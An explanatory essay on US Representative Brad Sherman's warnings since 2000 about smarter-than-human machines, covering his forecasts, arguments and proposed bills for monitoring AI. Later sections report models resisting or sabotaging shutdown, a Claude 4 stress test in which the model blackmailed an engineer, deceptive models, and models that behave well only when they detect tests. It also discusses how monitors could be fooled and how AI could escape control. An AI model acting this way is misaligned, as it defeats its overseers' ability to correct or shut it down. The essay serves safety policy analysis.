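# Brad Sherman's warnings about machines smarter than humans

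## Who Brad Sherman is, and what he has predicted since 2000

Brad Sherman is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from the San Fernando Valley in Los Angeles. Since 2000 he has argued that computer or genetic engineers may produce minds smarter than human ones, and that humans could then stop being the dominant species on Earth. When he first said so in the House, he believed nobody had raised the subject there before.

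Brad Sherman is an accountant and tax lawyer. The *Resume* from his office lists degrees from UCLA and Harvard Law School, an inactive accountant's licence, a State Bar certificate in tax law and some teaching in Harvard's International Tax Program. He chaired California's elected tax commission from 1991 to 1995 and entered the House in 1997. In June 2026 he survived a primary challenge and went on to face the Republican Larry Thompson in November, according to JNS's *Sherman advances in California primary, defeats J Street-backed challenger*. Cook Political Report's *California CA-32 House 2026* rates the seat Solid Democratic. Sherman does not have a scientific background and has never claimed one. In 2000 he told the House that he had not had a chance to read the book on intelligent machines he was citing.

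His committee seats have mattered more to the subject than his training. He sat on the Science Committee from 1998 to 1999, from 2003 to 2007, and again from 2019, and heard from four technology experts there in 2003. He has sat on Foreign Affairs since 1997. An earlier *Resume* from Brad Sherman's office lists him as chair of that committee's subcommittee on terrorism and nonproliferation from 2007 to 2010, and he held a hearing on genetic technology there in 2008. His third committee, Financial Services, has the least to do with engineered minds, but it deals with lending, and software that wrongly refuses people loans is one of the nearer harms he mentions before turning to the one that worries him. The 2026 *Committees and Caucuses* page from his office lists only Foreign Affairs and Financial Services.

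In 2000 he had no seat on the Science Committee either. He gave floor speeches, which any member can do and which don't require anyone to act.

### A fourth threat

On 17 May 2000, near the end of a speech about trade with China and the World Bank, Sherman raised a third topic. He said his staff had advised him to avoid it, telling him "you will be the only one talking about it, you will look weird." Congressional Record (2000), the official transcript, shows that he went on to discuss dangers to the human species. He thought three already received serious attention: nuclear proliferation, environmental catastrophe and overpopulation. He wanted to add a fourth, "an issue really without a name", which he called engineered intelligence.

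The term covered several technologies. Biological engineers might work down from human DNA or up from chimpanzee DNA to create an animal much smarter than a sheepdog but less self-aware than a person. They might also create something more intelligent than any human who has ever lived. Silicon engineering could produce the same two results. One machine would be almost self-aware, and people would argue over whether it was property or a constitutional equal. Another would be considerably smarter than its makers and might not accept them as peers or masters. Nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules, could blur the line between biological and silicon engineering, for instance by fusing chips with brain cells.

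Sherman's first version of engineered intelligence covered created minds both below and above the human level. He worried about humans enslaving the lesser ones and about the greater ones replacing humans. His focus then shifted to the greater ones, and in a later keynote he defined engineered intelligence as the attempt, by either kind of engineer, at "intelligence beyond that of a human being." What follows usually uses the term in this narrower sense. He returned to the slavery question in 2023, as something "off to the side."

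On 6 June 2000, just under three weeks after the first speech, Sherman noticed that an hour of floor time was unused and took it without preparation. The best-known passage of this speech is on page H3913 of the Congressional Record (2000), without a speaker's name. His name appears four pages earlier, where the presiding member gives "the gentleman from California (Mr. Sherman)" 60 minutes. He spent most of that time on the fall of the Soviet Union, missile defence, Iran, the estate tax and Social Security. He then said that so many hard topics left him "longing for a greater level of intelligence", and so turned to intelligence beyond the human level. The subject appears once in the transcript as "remembered intelligence", almost certainly a mishearing. In both speeches he said he would propose a national commission.

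### The dates

He gave no year for smarter-than-human machines in either speech. The "20 years or 30 years or 50 years" in the May speech refers to biological engineering. In June he asked how many decades it would be before a computer screen lit up with the question "am I alive?", but he did not answer. His closest thing to a forecast covered both biological engineering and machines. He said it would not happen that decade, maybe not the next, and perhaps not before he and the other balding members were dead, but certainly while some of the younger people at the back of the room were still alive. This rules out very little, since someone aged 20 that evening would turn 80 in 2060.

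He became more specific later. The only source for 2005 is Sherman himself, who quoted his UCLA commencement address from that year when he gave another on 14 June 2026. His office published the text as *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026). The other sources are his keynote to a healthcare technology conference, *Engineered Intelligence* (Sherman, 2007), a floor speech in *Issues of the Day* (Sherman, 2023), and his office's web page for his 2026 bill, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*.

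| When and where | What he forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| June 2000, House floor | Engineered intelligence of either kind, within the lifetime of younger people present | Decades away, no year |
| June 2005, UCLA | A self-aware computer far beyond human capacity, in roughly three decades | About 2035 |
| December 2007, keynote (revised text, 2013) | A computer that exceeds human intelligence, in roughly 25 years, on the authority of witnesses from 2003 | 2028 if the count starts at their hearing, 2032 if it starts at the keynote |
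| April 2023, House floor | AI that is truly intelligent and may be self-aware, in the second half of the century | After 2050 |
| 2026, bill page | AI that surpasses human intelligence within a few years, on the authority of Sam Altman and others | Around 2030 |

Sherman's forecasts kept the arrival of machines smarter than humans roughly a generation away until 2023, when he moved the predicted date at least 15 years later. He then predicted that they would arrive much sooner than he had ever forecast before.

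Some of that movement may reflect a change in what Sherman was predicting. In 2005 he forecast self-awareness and very great intelligence together. His 2026 statement is about intelligence alone, and he has long held that a machine could have one without the other. But this cannot explain all of the movement, because his date for intelligence alone also moved later and then earlier. He put it around 2030 in the keynote, "decades" away in 2023, and a few years away in 2026.

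### Four witnesses and a "consensus"

The 25-year figure in the keynote traces back to a House Science Committee hearing on 9 April 2003 about nanotechnology and a bill to fund research on it. The transcript is the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). The four witnesses were Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and AI pioneer whose book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* was the one Sherman had not read; Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a nanotechnology centre at Rice University; Langdon Winner, a political scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute; and Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, a group concerned with the long-term prospects of nanotechnology.

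After his five minutes ran out, Sherman asked each member of the panel how many years it would take any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence surpassing that of any known human. He told them to "just shout out a number of years" and to make it longer than anyone would hold them to.

Kurzweil said 26 years, or 2029. Colvin said 45, or 2048. Winner said "Actually, I hope never", and asked why public money should go toward a race of post-humans. Peterson said 25 to 30 years, or 2028 to 2033, and added that she was surprised the question had come up.

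In the keynote, Sherman summarized these answers as "the consensus of experts testifying" that in roughly 25 years a computer would pass the Turing test (in which a person exchanging typed messages has to tell a machine from a human) and, more importantly, would exceed human intelligence. That is a generous reading, since two of the four answers are near 25 years, the third is almost double that, and the fourth is a wish with no number. The three numerical answers average about 33 years, using the middle of Peterson's range. The Turing test did not come up in Sherman's question or any of the replies.

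Even a real consensus would have been weak evidence, because Sherman had just told the room that Kurzweil's published estimate was roughly 30 years, and the witnesses then answered aloud in turn, starting with Kurzweil. The two who agreed were also the two most comfortable with this sort of forecast. Kurzweil had already published his, and Peterson remarked that people often called her work science fiction. Colvin plainly doubted the value of the exercise. Later in the hearing she told another member that worries about a superior intelligence taking over were too distant to study with any accuracy, and that technology forecasting "is a dangerous game".

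Still, the hearing influenced how Sherman talks. Winner complained there that nanotechnology was heading toward "a successor species to the human being". Kurzweil immediately objected to the phrase because he expected people to enhance themselves and remain one species. Sherman had spoken of "our successors" in 2000, and the full title of his keynote is "Engineered Intelligence: Creating a Successor Species". Peterson said that a picture of the world 30 years out that sounds like science fiction might be wrong, but one that doesn't is definitely wrong. Sherman credited her with this saying in the keynote and repeated it without naming her in 2023 and 2026.

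The text of the keynote is hard to date. Sherman gave the speech on 10 December 2007, but the version on his website is marked "Updated October 2013", and the revision did more than correct typing errors. One footnote cites a magazine article from spring 2008. Sherman also uses the past tense when he writes that he "chaired" the nonproliferation subcommittee, a post he held until 2010. The sentence about the consensus may be what his audience heard in 2007, or he may have written it six years later. The same is true of his assurance that "we will have far more than six years to consider the implications".

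### ChatGPT and the broken test

By April 2023, the chatbot ChatGPT had been public for about five months. Two days before Sherman's speech, Speaker Kevin McCarthy brought House members together to hear two MIT professors, Torralba and Madry, talk about AI. Sherman came away convinced that AI "clearly has met the Turing Test".

The keynote's 25 years would have run out in 2028 at the soonest, but half of the prediction came true in 2023. Sherman then moved the other half later rather than earlier. He opened his speech by calling engineered intelligence an issue "that will not affect us until the second half of this century".

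Sherman said the Turing test was no longer valid because a computer with the whole internet to draw on can mimic a human reply by looking at how people have replied to similar remarks. Alan Turing, working in the 1940s and 1950s, could not have imagined the internet, he said. He borrowed the professors' comparison with a parrot, which may say the right thing without understanding the words. He said a new test was necessary and that AI would probably not be intelligent "the way I would view it for decades".

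This is a rough account of ChatGPT. The model composes answers using internal weights already set by training on an enormous amount of text, so it does not need to go through the internet for each question. Sherman could accept this correction and keep his main point, since fluent imitation may well fall short of understanding.

The step from there to "decades" is weak. If the Turing test turns out to be a bad gauge, then passing it is little evidence that real machine intelligence is either close or far away. Sherman gave no separate reason for a long wait, and he did not say what the new test should measure. Later in the same speech he said that AI was ahead of genetic engineering in the race to the next level of intelligence, and "progressing at the speed of computing", which fits poorly with a date after 2050.

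Three years later, Sherman no longer predicted a long wait. On the page for his 2026 bill, which proposes federal research on keeping AI from developing goals of its own, he justifies the urgency with a forecast he credits to "Sam Altman and others", that AI will overtake human intelligence in a few years. Altman runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He is a slightly odd authority for Sherman to choose, because further down the same page Sherman accuses the AI industry of spending heavily to convince the public that its product is benign. Perhaps Sherman thinks the industry's alarming predictions deserve more trust than its reassurances, though an AI company also has a commercial interest in people believing that its technology will soon be very powerful.

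He has not explained the change on that page or in the UCLA address, where he gave no new year for computers. He told the graduates about the 2005 forecast, joking about "the prophet that I obviously am", but did not mention the 2023 one.

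## Why he thinks a smarter mind could displace humanity

Sherman has changed his predicted dates a great deal since 2000, but not his reasons for worrying. He argues that humans run the planet because they are the most intelligent things on it, so a more intelligent kind of being could take it from them. Since at least 2003 he has added that the new mind would also have to be ambitious. He thinks computers might never become ambitious, but that anything made from DNA almost certainly would be.

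### Power and feedback

"Intelligence is the most powerful thing on Earth," Sherman told UCLA graduates in June 2026, according to the text his office published. He added that those who have it dominate every part of the planet except, he joked, the campus of USC, UCLA's local rival. He had also credited intelligence with fire, nuclear fusion and an endless supply of cat videos in his 2023 floor speech.

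This is hard to dispute as an account of how humans came to dominate other animals, but it is less obviously true between minds that are already intelligent. The cleverest people do not run most countries, and a genius alone on an island would not get far with nuclear fusion, which took thousands of people building on earlier written work. Sherman could answer that the differences between people are too small for us to learn much from them. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a philosophy paper about the motives of artificial minds, describes all human minds as a small, fairly tight cluster among the minds that could exist. If so, the careers of clever people are poor evidence about a machine far outside the cluster, though this does not show that such a machine would be all-powerful.

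Sherman expects machines to become smarter than humans because people will use intelligent computers to build more intelligent ones. In a December 2007 keynote, he called this "a positive feedback loop". Such a loop can speed up or slow down. Suppose one advance improves AI by 10 points on some scale and helps engineers find the next advance. If each gain is half the size of the one before, the total never passes 20 points. If each gain is a fifth larger than the one before, the total grows without limit. Sherman did not explain in the keynote why he expected the gains to continue.

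Still, more recent statements from the AI industry lend support to this part of the keynote. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned in a blog post that AI may soon be able to advance itself without human involvement, Axios reported. According to the office of Rep. Whitesides, one of Sherman's House colleagues, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement in July 2026 about automated AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace that development deliberately.

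The loop gives a machine more intelligence, but it does not give it a reason to harm anybody.

### The Neanderthals

In the keynote, Sherman said a higher level of intelligence last arose about 50,000 years ago, when our ancestors "said hello to the previously most intelligent species". He added, "It did not work out so well for the Neanderthals." He repeated the joke in 2023 and 2026, and it is on the web page for his bill.

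One extinction can prove that a species can be the most intelligent on Earth, or close to it, and still vanish after another arrives, but it cannot show how likely this is. Sherman also omits the evidence he would need to show that our ancestors were the more intelligent of the two species, and that their intelligence decided the outcome rather than numbers, disease or climate.

Our ancestors and the Neanderthals were both evolved animals that needed food and territory and had inherited an urge to survive, but Sherman thinks computers may have no such urge. His comparison therefore suits a genetically engineered rival much better than an electronic one, yet he applies it to both. Another difference is that the Neanderthals did not build our ancestors. In 2023 Sherman counted it as an advantage for humans that they are designing AI and "may understand what we are doing while we are doing it",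 though he sounded less hopeful when he added, "We might."

### The box

Some people reply that a computer can't hurt anyone, however clever or malevolent, because it is in a box. Sherman answered in the keynote that some humans would "sell hands to the Beelzebub, in return for a good stock tip." In the 2026 address, he said they would sell "humanity" instead. The older version makes the point better because a boxed computer has no hands.

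This is probably the best part of his argument. A computer stays contained only if everyone with access behaves well indefinitely, because one person who would profit could let it out. That could happen even if the computer doesn't want to get out. AI companies already sell agents that browse the web and run code for their customers, so ordinary commerce has given AI systems many ways to act in the world.

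If a machine has no aims of its own, the ability to act in the world makes it a more powerful tool, and the danger lies in what its owner wants. Brad Sherman takes that danger seriously, but on the page for his 2026 bill, his office sets aside AI "as a tool in human hands" and concentrates on the possibility that it will become a "creature" with objectives of its own.

### The washing machine and the mouse

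Sherman distinguishes a creature from a tool mainly by its ambition. In the keynote, he took comfort that a computer could be intelligent, or even self-aware, without being ambitious. By ambitious he meant having a survival instinct and wanting to change the world to stay alive, and usually wanting to spread as well. He said his washing machine does not seem to care whether he turns it off, but his pet mouse does.

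In 2023 Sherman described a self-aware AI as one that knows it exists, and that it exists on a planet where it can affect other things. An AI could know all this and still be indifferent to it. At UCLA he compared such a mind to "a gross oversimplification of Zen Buddhism", in which a mind does not care whether it continues to exist.

He has suggested two informal tests for ambition in a computer. In The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003), he says a computer won't be self-aware and ambitious unless it demands the minimum wage. Twenty years later, he told the House that if the largest computer were told its owner planned to unplug it and sell it for parts, it would help work out the price.

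The mouse has an urge to survive and the far more capable computer apparently does not, which does show that the urge is not a by-product of intelligence. The washing machine example shows much less, because a washing machine cannot represent the possibility of being turned off, let alone do anything about it. We cannot infer from its lack of an urge to survive whether a machine that can do both would have one.

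The two tests have a similar weakness. A chatbot can produce a demand for wages because people have written many such demands, and a machine that did have plans might do better to hide them. Sherman recognized part of this problem in 2023, when he wanted researchers to look for signs that an AI knows they are monitoring it.

### DNA and silicon

Sherman attributes the difference between the mouse and the machine to ancestry. Every living thing has inherited its DNA from ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce. He said in the keynote that microbes that did not seek to survive or replicate "didn't". He therefore considers DNA "inherently ambitious". Computers have no such ancestry. In 2023 he drew the same contrast using a cockroach, which is not "okay with being unplugged" when somebody tries to step on it.

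The biology here is sound. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* gives the same reasoning: evolution selects whole organisms, and an organism that fails to maintain itself does not pass on its patterns, so self-preservation becomes foundational. A different selection process can produce something different. Bostrom also agrees with Sherman this far. He would expect an evolved alien to care about food, injury and offspring, but thinks an artificial mind need not care about any of them for their own sake.

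For this reason Sherman fears genetic engineering as much as AI, and sometimes more. At UCLA he said that whatever genetic engineers produce "will not be just a tool. It will be a creature." In 2000, according to the Congressional Record, he repeated a friend's remark that humanity's last decision might be whether its replacements are carbon-based or silicon-based. He has used the remark ever since, although in the keynote he said a mixture was more likely, beginning with humans who use drugs, altered DNA or implanted chips to become more intelligent. Even in the 2023 speech in which he put AI ahead, he said that headlines about CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, might matter more than those about ChatGPT. He expects genetic engineering to be hard to limit because it will begin by curing diseases.

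Sherman usually describes a very large mammal that outscores people's children or grandchildren on the law school admission test. In 2003 he described it as weighing 900 pounds, with two 50-pound brains, four hands and six feet. In the keynote it weighed 2,000 pounds and had a 300-pound brain, and by 2026 it weighed 1,000 pounds and had a 90-pound brain.

These brains would not guarantee superhuman intelligence, since whales have far larger brains than humans but are not smarter. An urge to survive isn't enough to make an animal dangerous either, because even mice have one. An engineered mammal would also take years to grow up and could not copy itself in seconds as a computer program can, so humans would have much longer to notice a mistake.

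Sherman has also undermined the claim that engineered animals must be ambitious. In the 2023 speech, he worried that North Korea's ruler, Kim Jong-un, and others like him would use genetics to create submissive humans, and he wanted rules against engineering people of "impaired will". If engineers can weaken the will that evolution supplied, DNA makes ambition the default but doesn't guarantee it.

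### A robot that only wants to play chess

A larger problem with his hope for computers is that it treats the urge to survive as an instinct that a machine either has or lacks. Less than three months after Sherman's keynote, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave a talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), in which he described a machine that would resist being turned off even though it had no such instinct.

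Omohundro's example is a chess-playing robot, and he assumes only that it takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. The robot can't play chess once someone turns it off, so being turned off is a very bad outcome by its own standard, and a sufficiently powerful robot will act to prevent it. Omohundro expected it to seek more resources and copy itself to other machines for the same reason. He thought this would hold whether engineers built it from neural networks or anything else, and that the robot would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. A boxed machine could therefore escape without relying on Sherman's greedy human.

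Suppose the robot expects to win 500 more games if it stays on and none if it is turned off. If resisting shutdown would take the time it needs to win 10 games, it would still win 490 by resisting. If its goal is only to win the present game, it has no reason to resist once that game is over. It also has no reason to resist if its owner is about to replace it with a better robot that will win 600.

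The argument does not cover every machine. Bostrom, who developed it further, assumes an agent with a goal that "extends some way into the future". In a fairly wide range of conditions, such an agent would value its survival as a means to that goal, even if it placed no value on survival itself. He adds that software can easily be copied exactly, so an artificial agent may care more about keeping its goals intact than about keeping any particular machine running. This makes Sherman's spare-parts test unreliable, because a program that had already copied itself elsewhere could help sell its old hardware without losing anything.

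Sherman now recommends *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes a version of this case. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI if anyone builds it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Sherman told graduates at UCLA that Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to become self-aware and self-directed, find humanity "annoying and threatening", and quickly dispose of it.

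The self-awareness is largely Sherman's addition. The book does not discuss machine consciousness, and its argument does not depend on machines having feelings. On its website, the answer to *Are you saying machines will become conscious?* is "Not necessarily". In *Computers Don't Want* (Computational Complexity, 2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow points to the third chapter, where Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI has no wants of its own but hold that people can reason about it as though it did. Fortnow has no doubt that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but he questions whether treating computers as though they had wants is the right way to reason about them.

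Sherman's summary has some basis, however. A machine needs some representation of itself to work out that being turned off would spoil its plans. Sherman uses "self-awareness" to mean knowing that one exists in a world one can affect. This is close to such a representation and doesn't require inner experience. He has reason to watch for it, but he is wrong to suggest that a machine also needs an instinct before it will defend itself.

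Yudkowsky and Soares also differ from Sherman on evolution, which he uses to separate animals from computers. In an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares used it to compare the two. He argued that evolution gave humans a liking for sweet food but no interest in evolution's results, and that training may similarly give an AI aims slightly different from the ones its makers intended. The differences could be small while the AI is weak and become very large once it is more capable. If Soares is right, a computer could end up with goals that nobody chose for it, even without four billion years of ancestors. How often this would happen, and how badly it would end, is much less certain. A review in Lawfare finds the book's central thesis unproven. The review leaves open how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones could actually overthrow humanity,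 and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

Sherman can fairly reply that he already looks for more than ambition. He told the graduates that he wanted to prevent "self-awareness, ambition, survival instinct, and self-direction", and he developed his bill in consultation with Soares. Four days after the speech, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Sherman (2026) proposed a list of warning signs that includes "self-preservation as an instrumental strategy, or shutdown avoidance", which is Bostrom's point in almost the same words. Survival, the centre of Sherman's old definition, now has its own entry, separate from the list's signs of ambition, which are misalignment, recursive self-improvement, hacking and deception.

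But he has not revised the contrast between tool and creature to match. His second amendment from the same day is about AI systems "establishing their own goals and objectives", but the chess robot never establishes a goal. It resists its owner to carry out the goal its owner gave it.

### Unplugging and plotting

Sherman made two statements in 2026 that are hard to reconcile. In June he told the graduates that the most powerful computers yet built "don't seem to care if you unplug them", and that humanity might therefore "luck out". On the page for his bill, however, his office cites research published in the journal *Nature* on models capable of deception, cheating and "even plotting to murder in furtherance of a single goal". His office doesn't give the paper's title or the researchers' names, or explain the models' task, their instructions or how often they plotted.

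Both statements could be true, because a model might plot harm as a means to a goal and still place no value on its own survival. Sherman did not explain this to the graduates, though, and his remark about unplugging was already out of date as a description of how models behave. A year earlier, *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators* (Urbain, 2025), a report for the news agency AFP, had described a stress test of Anthropic's Claude 4. Under threat of being unplugged, the model blackmailed an engineer over an extramarital affair.

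In an exchange of comments on the newsletter Human Progress, one person cited other researchers' direct tests of shutdown, in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, despite an explicit instruction not to. Another person replied that the same models comply perfectly in other set-ups, depending on wording and framing. They thought this looked more like "sophisticated role-play" by a model trying to complete its task than a stable drive to stay alive.

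That is a good answer to anyone who thinks these models have ambition in Sherman's original sense, because a cockroach's urge to survive does not depend on how somebody words the threat. It is a weaker answer to Omohundro, whose robot also resists because it is trying to complete a task. These tests show that models can resist being turned off without any sign of a survival instinct, but not that a model would do so consistently or could succeed outside a test.

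Deception is even weaker evidence of ambition, because a model may deceive people on somebody else's behalf. Common Dreams reproduced a complaint from November 2025 that Google's Gemini had drawn on a user's past conversations and then lied about remembering them. According to the complaint, internal logs contained instructions to hide the feature. If so, Gemini was following its instructions.

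## His proposals for federal research and oversight

Researchers still can't say whether a model that resists shutdown in a test would do the same outside one. Since 2000, Sherman has responded to this kind of uncertainty by proposing that the government pay people to study engineered intelligence before it arrives. He first asked for a commission, then for a fixed share of research budgets, and in 2026 for a programme at NIST, the federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. So far, his proposals have led to little more than a clause in a law on nanotechnology.

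### A panel of Einsteins

Sherman said in a speech on 17 May 2000 that he was planning a bill to create a national commission on engineered intelligence (Congressional Record, 17 May 2000). He hadn't decided what form the bill should take and hoped to think it over with colleagues at dinner. By 6 June he expected to propose the commission "probably next Congress" and now described its subject as the ethics of engineered intelligence (Congressional Record, 6 June 2000). He thought lawmakers would need "a panel of Einsteins" to guide them. He also admitted that Washington traditionally creates a commission "when one does not know what to do".

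Sherman based his case for starting early on the history of the atomic bomb. Einstein and others alerted President Roosevelt to the power of nuclear science shortly before the Second World War, and by 1945 the bomb existed. Sherman thought the science had advanced faster than the ethics, and that the same would happen with engineered intelligence unless people started work on the ethics first. He wished scientists had warned the world's political leaders 20 or 30 years before anyone built a nuclear weapon.

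But 20 or 30 years before 1945 is 1915 to 1925, and physicists did not discover the neutron until 1932 or nuclear fission until 1938. They could have warned that atoms contain a great deal of energy, but they did not know how anybody would release it, so they could not have said which materials a government would need to control. A commission on engineered intelligence in 2000 would have had a similar problem. It could have discussed whether a thinking machine is property, but would have had trouble foreseeing that the big advances would come from training neural networks on enormous amounts of text. The better argument for an early commission is that it would have left Washington with some people who knew the subject when those advances came.

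Congress never created Sherman's commission, and he did not mention a bill for one in his 2023 or 2026 speeches. In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, but its main job was to work out how the United States could advance AI for defence, whereas Sherman had wanted a commission to ask what would happen if the technology succeeded too well.

### Five percent of nanotechnology

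Sherman had a better opportunity in 2003, when the Science Committee, on which he sat, took up a bill to fund nanotechnology research. The committee voted on his amendments on 1 May, three weeks after he had asked four witnesses to guess when machines would surpass people. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) describes the session.

The bill already provided for research on the societal and ethical concerns that nanotechnology raised. Sherman's first amendment clarified that this research included the implications of possibly developing "nonhuman intelligence", and the committee accepted it. His second would have required the government to spend 5 percent of its nanotechnology research budget on societal and ethical questions. He told the committee that nanotechnology was "every bit as explosive as nuclear technology". Some members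 supported him, but the committee voted the amendment down after a lively argument about whether Congress should set an amount.

The bill authorized $2.36 billion over three years, so 5 percent would have been $118 million, or a little over $39 million a year. That money would have covered nonhuman intelligence and everything else under the same heading, including nanotechnology's effects on the environment. If a tenth had gone to nonhuman intelligence, researchers would have had about $4 million a year to study it, a lot for such an obscure subject in 2003.

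There was precedent for setting aside a fixed share. The National Institutes of Health already had to spend at least 5 percent of its human genome budget on ethical, legal and social questions. Congress can reserve money this way before anyone knows whether there are enough good projects to spend it on. Without a reserve, however, an agency can satisfy a requirement to consider the ethics with very little work. The committee accepted Sherman's subject but refused to reserve money for it.

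The final law, S. 189, which President George W. Bush signed in December 2003, addressed the same subject in different words. Section 2(b)(10) requires the national nanotechnology programme to consider, among other societal concerns, the possible use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". This provision probably comes from Sherman's amendment, because the House committee had put the subject into its own version of the bill at his request. The new wording also covers people who make themselves smarter, but it leaves out the clever dogs and near-human servants he had worried about in 2000, which "nonhuman intelligence" could have covered.

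The clause was an early mention of superhuman AI in federal law, and Sherman deserves some credit for that. But it covered AI only as a possible product of nanotechnology. Today's models run on chips with nanoscale parts, so a determined official could perhaps have stretched the clause to cover them. Even so, researchers studying the hazards of tiny particles had little reason to ask how a neural network acquires its goals.

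Sherman has also asked DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for computers that are useful but have no ambition. This is more demanding than asking for a study, because engineers would have to design for the absence of ambition from the start.

### Ten percent of AI

In April 2023, Sherman doubled the percentage and applied it to AI, proposing that "10 percent of all the money we spend on AI research" go toward preventing self-awareness, volition and ambition in AI and monitoring for them. By volition he meant a will of the machine's own. He thought some of the money should perhaps also go toward finding out whether an AI knew that people were monitoring it for these traits.

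Sherman did not say who "we" were. If he meant the federal government, Congress could do what he asked through ordinary spending bills. If he meant the whole country, he was proposing something close to a tax on AI companies, though he did not say how the money would be collected. The second reading fits better with his complaint, in the same speech, that the private sector would try to make AI profitable and spend little on making it trustworthy.

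By 2026 Sherman was asking for far less than ten percent. His office writes on the page for his new bill that society is spending trillions of dollars to make AI more powerful, and that it is time to start spending "a few million" on defence against it. Ten percent of even $1 trillion would be $100 billion, while $5 million would be 0.0005 percent. The comparison is a little unfair, because much of those trillions must go on data centres and chips rather than on research, and "a few million" may be a figure of speech. Still, it is less than the $118 million he wanted for nanotechnology in 2003, before anyone had built the kind of machine he was worried about.

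Perhaps Sherman has learned what Congress will pay for. A few million dollars could support some university groups and a small team at NIST, but it would not buy much time on the largest computers, which researchers would need to train and study models comparable to the ones companies sell.

### The small box on top of the big box

Sherman calls his 2026 bill, the AI Research and Threat Assessment Act, "the most important legislation that I'll ever introduce". It would authorize federal research grants and establish an AI Research and Threat Assessment Program at NIST. Researchers would develop ways to monitor for and prevent self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication and any other sign that AI systems were setting their own goals.

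Brad Sherman explained the idea at UCLA with two boxes, according to the text from his office. The big box is AI, and the small box on top would monitor it for the dangerous traits and stop them from developing.

If the small box is much less intelligent than the big one, the big one may fool it. If it is just as intelligent, somebody will need to add a third box to monitor it. A less intelligent monitor can still work when checking is easier than doing, as it often is. A guard doesn't need to know how to crack a safe to notice somebody carrying one out of the building. But the guard does need to know what a theft looks like, and the bill would pay for research because nobody is sure what ambition looks like in a machine.

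Detecting ambition in a model also wouldn't prevent it. If the monitor raised an alarm, somebody would have to retrain the model, restrict it or turn it off. His office describes grants and a research programme, but it doesn't describe a duty on companies to install a monitor or an official with the power to act on the findings. NIST is well suited to the measurement work, but it is not a regulator. A company could therefore ignore a worrying result and keep running a profitable model.

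Sherman's office consulted Nate Soares on the bill, but that doesn't mean he wrote it. Soares probably doesn't think the bill is enough. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky want governments to stop anyone from building superhuman AI, because they don't believe researchers know how to control it. He could still welcome the bill as a start, or as a way of getting Congress to discuss the subject.

Sherman told the graduates on 14 June 2026 that he had "recently introduced" the bill. His office's page for it gives no bill number, list of cosponsors or total cost. The House Science Committee, which is responsible for NIST, passed ten AI bills that month, but Sherman's was not among them, according to the committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. That means little for a new bill, but Sherman no longer sits on the committee and can't press for it there as he did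 in 2003.

On 18 June, Sherman also drafted two amendments to the annual defence bill, which members use to carry their other ideas because Congress passes it almost every year. One would have been a "sense of Congress", a nonbinding statement of opinion, that the government should work with leading AI companies on research to control the same traits. It is more conciliatory than the page for his bill, where those companies are accused of doing very little. He may have had no choice, since they own the models that researchers would need to examine.

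The House Rules Committee's terms for debating the defence bill allowed members to offer only amendments that the committee had selected and printed, so submitting an amendment did not guarantee a vote on it.

### Can anyone measure ambition?

Some traits on Sherman's list are harder to detect than others. Self-replication is probably the easiest, because a program either has or hasn't copied itself to another machine. Self-preservation shows up in behaviour, but the results of shutdown tests have depended heavily on how researchers worded their instructions. Ambition is harder, because investigators have to infer a system's aims from its behaviour, and a system with bad aims might behave exactly like one with good aims for a long time.

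The other defence amendment is the closest Sherman has come to saying what the monitors should look for. It would broaden a definition in the defence bill to include any AI process that "may possess" certain capabilities or "indicator properties". One such capability is threatening the continuity of government or the chain of command, or causing people to lose control of critical infrastructure on a large scale. For self-awareness, he lists "the capacity to maintain and use an internal model of itself over time" and "self referencing consciousness".

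The first of these is too broad, since even a laptop that estimates its remaining battery life has a modest internal model of itself and updates it over time. Scientists have no accepted test for the second. Some of the signs of ambition are also doubtful. Misalignment means that a system's aims differ from the ones its makers intended, but a model that stops halfway through every task is misaligned without being ambitious. A model may also hack a computer because its owner asked it to. The amendment also lists "instrumental goal presentation", presumably a mistake for "preservation".

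A loose list like this would do much more harm as the basis for a prohibition than in a research programme, where a false alarm only wastes some time and investigators can drop indicators that prove useless.

Even a good list would not solve the problem of models that recognise tests. Suppose a model resists being turned off in one real case out of five but always complies when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. In 1,000 tests, researchers would see it resist about 20 times and conclude that it resists 2 percent of the time, when the true figure is 20 percent. Running more tests of the same kind would only make them more confident in the wrong number. So Sherman was right in 2023 to want researchers to check whether an AI knew they were watching, and this may be the most useful item on any of his lists.

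Researchers can look inside the model instead of relying on its behaviour. They can translate some of its internal activity into text, but they still lack a complete account of how a large model works, and their tools can give incomplete or incorrect results.

This is about as close as anyone has come to Sherman's small box. It supports his bill by showing that the research is possible and needs more work. But it also weakens the case for the bill, because if the field as a whole doesn't yet have a reliable monitor, a small federal programme is unlikely to produce one quickly.

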